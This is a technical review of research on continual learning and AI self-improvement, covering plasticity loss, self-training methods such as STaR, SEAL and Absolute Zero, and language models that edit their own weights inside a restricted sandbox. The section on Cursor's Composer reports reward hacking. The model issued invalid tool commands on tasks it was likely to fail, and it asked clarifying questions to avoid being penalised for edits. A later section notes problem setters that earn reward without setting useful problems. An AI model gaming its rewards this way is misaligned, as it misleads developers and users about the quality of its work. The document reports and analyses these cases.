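| 10 kinds of object, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both kinds of network fitted the training pictures equally well, so the difference showed only on held-out pictures. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, showed almost no difference. Its loss has a single lowest point, like the one-weight network's.

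A few passes through the first half of the pictures were enough to cause damage. Some training settings removed this damage, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the new weights bore little relation to the old ones.

Net2Net had found no such penalty. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues used the same pictures before and after enlarging the network, whereas Ash and Adams added new ones. Ash and Adams stress that their result does not contradict the success of fine-tuning, where a model with broad training adapts to a small amount of new data. The penalty applies to successors that have plenty of data and could have learned well from random weights.

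### Remedies and their reach in 2026

Ash and Adams proposed a simple repair, which they call shrink and perturb:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + small random number

λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 3 becomes roughly 1.5. In simple networks, shrinking all the weights lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change its top answer, so the successor keeps much of what the old network learned. In the experiments, the method closed the accuracy gap, and the networks fitted their training data faster than they did from a random start. Stronger shrinking generally improved accuracy but lengthened training.

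Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights throughout training let the picture network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, did better. At every step, it gives new random weights to a tiny share of the network's units, chosen from those the network uses least. With this method, the network that received classes five at a time no longer fell behind one trained from scratch. A system that uses the method inherits most of its weights but still needs new random ones throughout training.

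These tests used networks far smaller than today's language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for the problem in models with 5 million to 314 million weights that learned from text in several languages. It measured how well each model could still learn Vietnamese after training for different lengths of time. This ability declined in models of every size, but later in larger ones. A tenfold increase in size delayed the decline less than tenfold. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant. The paper predicts that even large models will lose the ability to adapt efficiently if they train for long enough, although its largest model is hundreds of times smaller than many in use.

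### Updates inside the rounding gaps

Liu and colleagues report separate figures for forgetting and learning with their in-cell method, which writes updates into the gaps left by rounding. The compressed model stores each weight as one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a stored 0.2 stands for every value from 0.15 to 0.25, so an update can raise the weight to 0.23 without changing the released file.

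In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six tasks in sequence. The researchers rehearsed earlier tasks throughout and renewed the file after every second task. At the end of each of two runs, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But its score right after learning a task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other.

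Retention was therefore high partly because there was little to retain from the later tasks. Liu and colleagues call the decline a loss of plasticity. The cause may differ from the one in Dohare's networks, because each update also uses up room inside the gaps, and tasks that came straight after a renewal were learned normally.

General ability declined too. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description, the model lost 13.7 points over the whole sequence, 8.2 of them after the first task. Scores on three other tests of general knowledge and common sense fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Each renewal lowered the score by only about 0.8 points on average, so most of the loss came from writing in the new knowledge.

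Another of their experiments compared sequential updates with a single combined update. A model that learned 3,000 facts together recalled 61.2% of them, while one that learned them in successive batches with rehearsal recalled 31.0%. Without rehearsal, batch learning led to only about a fifth of the recall achieved by the combined update. The model in these experiments gained facts but did not become better overall.

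### Products that change every few hours

Some companies already update the weights of a product from the way people use it. Cursor makes a code editor in which language models suggest and write code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company updates Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current checkpoint.
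2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, for example by recording whether they keep an edit.
3. It calculates a change to all the weights and applies it.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The speed matters because the rewards are then based on answers from nearly the same model that is being trained. In a comparison with live users, the updates to Composer 1.5 raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

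Cursor had earlier used the approach for Tab, which suggests the next piece of code as a person types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

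These gains from inherited weights are real and come from a product with many users, but they are modest and provide little evidence about the long run. One update every five hours would be about 1,750 a year, close to the number of tasks after which Dohare's network had lost much of its ability to learn. Composer's tasks are much more alike, so its ability to learn may not decline in the same way. The gains also depend on expensive earlier training. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

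Learning from users also gave Composer ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the share of answers with edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

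## Experiments on language models that train on material they produce

Cursor's Composer learns from its users' reactions, whereas a language model in self-training learns from answers, judgements or problems it has written itself. Self-training experiments differ mainly in how they separate good material from bad.

### Two early methods

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, taught a model to write out its reasoning before answering. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten worked examples of reasoning. Each round had four steps:

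1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
4. The original model trains on everything the program kept, with the hints removed, and the result starts the next round.

A model with 6 billion weights at first answered 36.6% of a set of commonsense questions correctly. STaR raised this to 72.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 60.0%. The model could hardly add two-digit numbers at first, but after 16 rounds of STaR it correctly solved 89.5% of addition problems with up to five digits. Progress was slower in school mathematics, where 46 rounds raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%.

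The check relied on correct answers that people had provided. It did not examine the reasoning, so on a question with five choices, a random guess had a one in five chance of getting bad reasoning accepted. Without the hints, the model stopped improving once it stopped solving new questions, because questions it got wrong added nothing to the training data.

Zelikman and colleagues started each round of training from the original model to avoid overfitting, so only the text the models wrote carried over between rounds, not the weights. Better models wrote better training data, but the procedure for producing and checking that data stayed the same.

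Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model to grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new requests and graded them out of five. Training raised the probability of the highest-graded answer relative to the lowest-graded one. They repeated this process, starting each round from the previous round's weights.

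| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people on which of two answers is better |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (starting examples only) | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Round 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge, although the later rounds included no new examples of grading. This suggests that it was getting better at improving itself, because the judge chooses the next round's training data. But most of the improvement in judging came from the starting examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether the later judge's choices would train a better successor than the first judge's, starting from the same model.

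The win rates may overstate the progress. GPT-4 picked the winning answers, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings in such comparisons. The model's answers more than doubled in length over the three rounds. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models. However, the score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 60.3% in round 1 to 57.7% in round 3. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

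### SEAL: learning to write useful training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make each update more effective. Their method, SEAL, has the model write a self-edit, a text that determines how its weights will change. A self-edit can contain training material, training settings such as the learning rate, or both.

SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop applies a self-edit by ordinary fine-tuning:

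altered weights = fine-tune(current weights, self-edit)

The altered model is then tested, and the self-edit gets a reward of 1 if it helped and 0 if it didn't. The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

Suppose the model has to learn this invented passage: "A fire destroyed the wooden lighthouse at Carrow Point in 1869. Its granite replacement opened two years later." The passage would go through the loops as follows:

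1. The model reads the passage and writes five lists of things that follow from it. One list might include "The granite lighthouse opened in 1871." Each list is a self-edit.
2. For each list, a program copies the model, attaches a small adapter and fine-tunes the adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The altered copy answers questions such as "When did the granite lighthouse open?" without seeing the passage. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks its answers against reference answers.
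4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 three times for each list to reduce the effect of chance. If the average scores are 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 out of 5, the fourth list gets the reward.
5. The program discards all the altered copies. After doing this for 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model on the 50 winning lists.

The model that enters the next round has therefore been trained to write useful lists. The copies that memorised the date of the lighthouse are discarded. Because the model's weights carry over from round to round, it keeps its skill at preparing updates, but not the updates themselves.

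Each round needs new self-edits, because one that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but training was unstable, so they instead fine-tuned the model on the self-edits that performed best.

### What SEAL achieved

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, had to learn facts from encyclopedia passages. The test used 974 questions on 200 passages that the outer loop had not used.

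| Material for the update | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No update | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and lists by the model before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and lists by the model after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's score. Adding the model's own lists raised the score by a further 6.2 points before SEAL training and 13.5 points after it. After SEAL training, the small model's lists worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. They also worked better than the lists written before SEAL training when a model trained on all 200 passages in a single run.

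This is direct evidence that a model got better at improving itself, at least at learning facts from a passage. But a change to the prompt achieved as much. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different instructions for writing the material:

| Instruction | Before SEAL training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
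| Write a very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking the model for a long list, without any SEAL training, worked better than two rounds of SEAL training with the original instruction. Adding SEAL training to the long-list instruction raised the score by a few more points. The best instruction was to rewrite the passage, and nearly all of its gain from training came in the first round. Zweiger and colleagues also found diminishing returns after the second round with the original instruction, and suggest that the model quickly settles on breaking a passage into simple facts.

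The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In each self-edit, Llama 3.2, with 1 billion weights, selected which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or enlarged ones. It also selected the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and which parts of the text to learn from. After SEAL training on 11 puzzles, the model generated five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before SEAL training. Without any update to its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles.

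The percentages make the result look more impressive than it is. The researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a single configuration chosen by people solved all eight. The model could therefore have scored well by finding one good configuration and reusing it, without learning to adapt its settings to each puzzle.

In both experiments, people again supplied the reference answers used as the check. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context, which would let SEAL use texts that come without questions. The check would then depend on how well the model writes questions.

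### Forgetting and cost

The main experiments tested each update separately or made one large update. To see whether updates could build on one another, Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in sequence and kept the altered weights each time. Its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though performance did not collapse completely. The outer loop had rewarded the model only for learning the current passage.

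One remedy is to test an update for forgetting before accepting it. *STABLE* (2025) applies such a test to self-edits in the style of SEAL, limiting how much old knowledge an update may damage. Pari also told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. SEAL's inner loop uses ordinary fine-tuning, so it would have to change to benefit from this.

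SEAL also requires a lot of computation. Many kinds of reinforcement learning can score an answer with one forward pass or a simple comparison, but SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With 50 passages, five lists per passage and three repetitions, a round takes 750 fine-tuning runs. This took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

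A later version of the paper found that the method helps larger models more, according to VentureBeat. Pari said the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or other model designs. Zweiger said in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

### Letting the model choose how to study

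In the experiment with passages, people wrote the instruction for what kind of material the model should produce. Because the choice of instruction mattered so much, a model that could find better instructions might keep improving its own updates. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The model wrote its own instructions and chose its training settings, and the outer loop rewarded the choices that led to the best updates.

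In one version, the model relied only on what its weights had learned in earlier rounds. In another, it also saw an archive with the two best and two worst instructions so far, which started with four from SEAL. The researchers compared both versions with two of SEAL's fixed instructions, again on 200 held-out passages:

| Rounds of outer-loop training | Fixed: list implications | Fixed: rewrite | Model's own, no archive | Model's own, with archive |
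|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model with the archive first chose a learning rate so high that the update ruined its answers. Two similar failures then entered the archive as bad examples, and the next round went much better. The archive had worked as intended, but the improvement didn't last. The model never wrote an instruction good enough to replace either of the two best ones from SEAL. The five instructions it wrote in each training round also became nearly identical, with their similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best result, 45.1%, was below what the same model achieved with the fixed rewriting instruction before any training.

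Without the archive, the model increasingly wrote metaphors and paradoxes, such as comparing an idea in the passage to a gear in a machine. Cheong and colleagues suggest that these preserve few of the tested facts, which would explain why the score barely changed.

The rewriting instruction's score fell steadily from 50.3% to 40.7%, which is surprising because the same instruction had improved in SEAL. Unlike SEAL, Cheong and colleagues trained the altered copies only on the rewritten text, not the original passage, so that any gain would come from the model's own material. The winning rewrites also got shorter each round, perhaps because short ones contain fewer mistakes, so they probably held fewer facts. Including the original passage may have protected SEAL from this loss, much as keeping the original data protects against model collapse. However, the new study also used a different model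 and marker, kept two winners per passage instead of one, and reused settings that Zweiger's team had tuned for the older model.

Here the model controlled part of its own improvement procedure, and its weights carried over through four rounds of training. It learned to avoid very bad choices but did not improve on the best instruction people had given it. Cheong and colleagues think that rewarding new kinds of instruction might keep the search from narrowing so quickly.

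### Models that set their own problems

SEAL and STaR both need a supply of questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by having one model write programming problems and solve them, and by running the programs in Python to check its answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 1, the model might have to find the output for 5, which is 11, or an input that gives 11. It might also have to write the program from several inputs and outputs.

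Python runs each proposed program and discards the ones that fail. It also determines whether the model's solution is right. The reward for setting a problem depends on the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The reward for setting a problem is 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it solves it in six. This favours problems that are hard but possible for the current model, so the problems should get harder as the model improves. The same weights learn both to set problems and to solve them, and they carry over throughout.

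Training on self-made problems improved the models' scores on tests written by people. Larger coding models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-weight model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. "Zero" refers only to the problems used in this stage, because the models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code.

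Absolute Zero trains part of the model's own improvement procedure, because the model also learns to set problems. But the reward for setting a problem measures how difficult the problem is for the model, not how much the model learns by solving it. A tedious calculation can receive as high a reward as a problem from which the model learns a new method, so a higher reward does not show that the later problems are better training material.

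R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two models together from the same base model, a Challenger and a Solver. It checks answers using the models themselves, for example by how often the Solver gives the same answer, which is less reliable than using Python. If the correct answer is 15 but six of eight attempts give 12, the Solver is rewarded for answering 12. *R-Diverse* (2026) says this kind of training is often unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. One cause is that the problems only look varied. For example, sharing 12 apples among four children and dividing a 12-mile walk into four equal stages require the same calculation. Systems that compare problems only within the current batch can also return to old types of problem in later rounds.

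### Why the gains stall

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately tested two parts of such systems: the gate, which decides which problems enter training, and the reward for solving them. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, even one that only measured whether the model's answers agreed with one another. Without the gate, none of these rewards prevented collapse.

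In the same study, giving the problem setter access to the correct answers while still rewarding the solver for agreement made training collapse faster than when neither had access. The setter supplied clean problems, on which the solver quickly learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. Absolute Zero avoids this combination by using Python as both the gate and the source of the reward.

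A stable run can still stop improving. *π-Play* (2026) describes a system for search and reasoning in which an examiner sets problems and a teacher with extra information helps a student learn from them. After one round, the student matched or beat the results that Dr. Zero, a rival self-play system, reached after three. In the second round, most of the models improved only modestly, and one with 4 billion weights slipped from 250 to 249.7 points. Further rounds brought little or no improvement, so π-Play plateaued sooner than Dr. Zero, though at a higher level.

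In a 15-round run by Wang and colleagues, performance peaked in the fourth round. They report that several other studies also found gains that stalled or reversed over many rounds. One explanation they cite is that the problem setter learns to earn its reward without setting useful problems. Self-training can also reduce the variety of a model's output outside problem solving. According to the July survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, long conversations that models hold with themselves drift towards the same patterns whatever the topic.

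The plateau may also reflect limits on what self-training can teach. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used puzzles in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The number of possible combinations grows from 8 with three people to 256 with eight. The experiments included repeated training on the same puzzles and training that moved from easy puzzles to hard ones. Self-training brought out abilities the model already had, but without an outside signal it did not reliably teach the model to solve much harder puzzles. Results were similar on a more realistic collection of reasoning problems.

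Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a related diagnosis in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. Based on experiments on coding, they argue that the loop keeps producing more data, but the data contain nothing new that the model can learn. They propose three remedies. The first is to let the problem setter, solver and checker take turns getting ahead, so that a stronger role can train a weaker one. The second is to give the model more weights and computing time as the problems get harder, and the third is to bring in information and tasks from outside. A system that used the second remedy could still keep its old weights, for instance by widening the network, but it would need a larger network each time it stopped improving.

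## Experiments on networks that write changes into their own weights

In the self-training experiments, including SEAL, gradient descent still computed the new weights. Some researchers have instead let a network compute the new values itself, either with a formula built into the network or with code that a language model writes to edit the stored weights.

### A matrix that changes as it reads

A layer multiplies its input by its weights, which form a table of numbers called a matrix. In 1992 and 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a network that keeps rewriting its own weight matrix while it runs. Few people tried the idea until Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a version that works in modern networks.

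At every step, the matrix W receives an input and produces four things: an output, a "key" k, a "query" q and a learning rate β. Leaving out some simple functions that keep the numbers in range, it then changes as follows:

new W = W + β × (Wq − Wk) × kᵀ

Wk is the matrix's current output for the key, and Wq is its output for the query. The update moves the first towards the second. Suppose the key has length 1, the matrix gives 2 for the key and 3 for the query, and β is 0.5. After the update, the matrix gives 2.5 for the same key, which closes half the gap. This is much like a gradient step in the one-weight network, except that the target comes from the network rather than from training data. Multiplying a column of numbers by the row kᵀ produces a table of changes, one for each weight, so a single step can alter every weight in the matrix.

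Some of those weights produce the keys, queries and learning rates, so each update can also affect the size and direction of later ones. Irie and colleagues point out that such a network could in principle learn to learn, learn to learn to learn, and so on. But the formula never changes, and the network is useful only if W starts from good values, which come from ordinary gradient training. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix to learn tasks one after another, and describes the starting matrix as the layer's only trainable weights. It also uses four learning rates instead of one, so the part of the matrix that produces outputs can change at a different speed from the parts that control the updates.

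Irie and colleagues tested their network on classifying new items after seeing a few labelled examples, and on playing several games with levels generated by a program. It performed about as well as competing methods. However, the network starts each new sequence from the trained matrix, so it loses any changes it made to its weights during the previous one. The mechanism is therefore a form of short-term memory, and the experiments do not test whether a network can build on its changes for long.

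### Memories that change at different speeds

In their work on Nested Learning, Behrouz and colleagues at Google try to bridge short-term and long-term memory. They treat a model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own stream of information. Their model, HOPE, combines a part that learns its own update rule with a "continuum memory system", whose modules change at different speeds. A fast module can follow the current sentence while a slow one retains what recurs over a much longer text. They report promising results in language modelling, learning new facts, continual learning and reasoning over long texts.

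*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to images, describes it as five linked memories that store content, produce the keys and values, and control how fast the network learns and how much it retains. The stored content and the learning rule can therefore change together, which made the network unstable on images until the researchers limited the size of its steps.

HOPE's changes could last beyond one input if whoever runs the model kept the altered memories instead of resetting them. The model would then differ for every user or history of use, which companies avoid by freezing the weights.

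### A stronger model edits a weaker one

In November 2026 several groups published work on "weight-space programming", in which a language model examines a network's stored weights and writes new values into them. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) notes that, despite the similar name, this has little in common with "fast weight programmers", the family that includes the self-referential matrix. A fast weight programmer is first trained with gradients, then applies a built-in formula at every step of its input. In weight-space programming, a language model decides what to change, usually in another network, and the result is a new checkpoint.

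This line of research began with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of various networks and asked it to identify, repair or write them without gradients. One network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The car failed in all 256 attempts, but after Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 attempts.

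Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its network for the game Breakout scored 517 points on average, against 25 for a network the researchers had trained. In another game, Seaquest, Astra reached only about 60% of the trained network's score. Maier (2026) observes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra first devised a way to play, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. This takes skill, but it doesn't require understanding weights that came from training.

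The experiment closest to self-improvement used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra had a Python session with access to the model's weights and could run the model up to 50 times, with many problems in each run. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
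| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra needed 158 turns of conversation and 20.3 hours for this, including 4.7 hours waiting during an outage, according to *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026).

### Removing a direction from a matrix

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the hidden state, which passes from layer to layer. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra found a direction u in which the small model's hidden state shifts when the model starts to loop. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one example of productive reasoning and one of reasoning that went in circles. It ran the small model on all eight texts, averaged the hidden states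 for each kind, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1 to get u.

The edit then changes a matrix W through which a layer writes its output:

new W = W − α × u × uᵀ × W

A case with only two numbers in the hidden state shows what this does. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let W be:

```
3    4
4   −3
```

The product uᵀW measures how far each column of W points along u. For the first column it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and for the second it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. So the first column lies entirely along u and the second is at right angles to it. With α = 0.5, the edit takes away half of the first column and leaves the second alone:

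```
1.5    4
2     −3
```

The layer now writes half as much in the looping direction and the same amount as before in the other. With α = 1, the first column would become zero. With α = 6, it would become (−15, −20), so the layer would push the hidden state away from looping whenever it used that column.

Astra tested several edit strengths (α) on practice problems. The original model solved about 9%. Applying α = 1 to every column in two layers raised this to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. The final edit applied α = 6 to only 64 columns in each layer and reached 55%. An edit in a random direction gave 12.5%, so the gain depended on the direction of the edit and not just on disturbing the weights.

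### How impressive the edit was

Takehi's group acknowledged that the edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier adds that each budget of runs was tried only once and that the results were erratic. With 25 runs, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the instruction-following score was lower than with 10 runs. The main result is solid, since an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the published logs and repeated the evaluation.

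Astra took ten hours to settle on its edit and spent about eight of them choosing the columns and strengths. Barry replaced this search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers within given limits, which took about a minute per calculation. Using Astra's direction, the new edit changed an eighth as many weights, and the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. The model still scored 47.8% when the direction came from a simple program that detects repetition, with no language model involved in making the edit.

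Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have done exactly what Astra did, because contrasting two kinds of text to find a direction is a known technique. He compares direct editing to changing a compiled program by hand, and expects AI to speed up AI research by improving training instead. This seems right for current leading models, in which training changes far more than one direction in two layers. However, self-improvement only requires a model to be able to do the work without a human researcher, not to do it better than one.

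Other tests of that ability from the same month had mixed results. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing weights, including some tasks that were impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the models that attempted all 42, with 0.535 out of 1. The strongest models could read small networks and write working controllers, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reported more success on a narrower task. Its editors received 16 examples and at most 50 runs, and wrote into the weights what a model would otherwise have picked up from examples in its input.

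Astra's game-playing networks had inputs labelled "agent" or "obstacles", which revealed much of the answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search, without any understanding of the weights. A system could still improve through search alone, but it would need enough quick tests to tell good edits from bad ones.

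### A model with access to its own weights

Takehi and colleagues left the case in which a model edits itself to future work. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, took it up less than three weeks later with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. A session goes as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics. It receives the graded answers, along with a summary of how many were right and how many ran out of tokens.
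2. At each turn it writes a short explanation and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads or changes the weights, answer practice problems with the original or edited weights, or record its hidden states while it processes chosen texts.
3. The session ends when the model has used up its 20 runs on problems or texts, or its time. It can submit an edit or withdraw.

The network edits a separate copy of its weights. The weights it reasons with don't change during the session, so a bad edit can't impair its ability to make further edits.

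The software switches off gradients and blocks any code that calculates them, uses a training algorithm, loads a model, starts another process or connects to the internet. It also rejects changes to the first and last parts of the network, and edits that only multiply a whole matrix by one number, because these could have an effect like changing the sampling settings. These rules exclude training but allow trial and error, which the model relied on heavily.

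The researchers also supplied part of the method. They instructed the model to study its unfinished answers, find the components responsible and test changes at several strengths. The Python session included functions to calculate the difference between two averages and to calculate W − αuuᵀW. The model still had to choose which texts to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly to edit them.

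It judges an edit mainly by a paired test, in which the model answers the same problems with the original and the edited weights, using the same random seeds. For each problem, the test subtracts the share of correct answers without the edit from the share with it, then averages the differences over all the problems. If the model goes from one correct answer in four to three on one problem, stays the same on another, and drops from two in four to one on a third, the differences are 0.5, 0 and −0.25. The average is about 0.083, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. The test also reports the standard error, which indicates how much of the gain could be due to chance.

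### The first successful edit

In its first session, the model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Each test was slow, so it ran only a few. It compared its hidden states on one answer that looped and one that finished, then tried to remove the difference from ten of its weight matrices. The edit helped on ten problems the model had picked because its answers to them looped, but not on a broader set of 30, and the model withdrew it.

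The researchers then lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which allowed many more tests. 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long. It first edited layers 56 and 48 of its 64 layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed a lot, but these edits mostly made the results worse. It then tried layer 8, where it took the difference between the average hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of it from two matrices (α = 0.05 in the formula).

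On 39 practice problems, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On the fairer test, which used 490 held-out problems with eight answers to each and the full 16,384 tokens, it rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain of at least 1.1 points would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small improvement.

### Eight sessions with a separate check

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could neither see nor use. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it once on 256 of these and reported the result, and the model decided whether to go ahead. It could also compare up to four edits in one run. The first eight sessions under these rules went as follows:

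| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Decision | Gain on 490 held-out problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 0.5 |
| 2 | One direction changed in layer 63, with α = 5 | 6.6 | Submitted | 4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Decay setting raised in layer 62 | 0.2 | Withdrew | – |
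| 6 | Decay setting lowered in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 6.6 |

The gain in session 1 could easily be luck, but those in sessions 2 and 8 could not. The 95% interval for session 8 is 5.0 to 8.1 points. The model also withdrew when its test results didn't justify submitting, which matters as much as the gains for a system meant to change itself repeatedly. It had also submitted nothing in two sessions under an earlier version of these rules.

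The check could filter out useless edits but not rank useful ones. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check but differed by about 6 points on the held-out problems. One possible reason is that the check limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while the held-out test allowed four times as many.

### What the edits improved

The edit in session 8 adds 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in each of the model's 48 linear-attention layers. These layers keep a running memory of the text and are related to the fast weight programmers described by Irie and colleagues. According to the model's own explanation, a higher bias makes this memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The largest gain came from this uniform change, which did not require the model to work out what individual weights do.

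Its effect was to let more answers finish. With the original weights, 33.6% of the answers to the held-out problems ran out of tokens. With the edit from session 8 it was 26.1%, and with the one from session 2 it was 28.8%. Dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives:

| Weights | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| After session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
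| After session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

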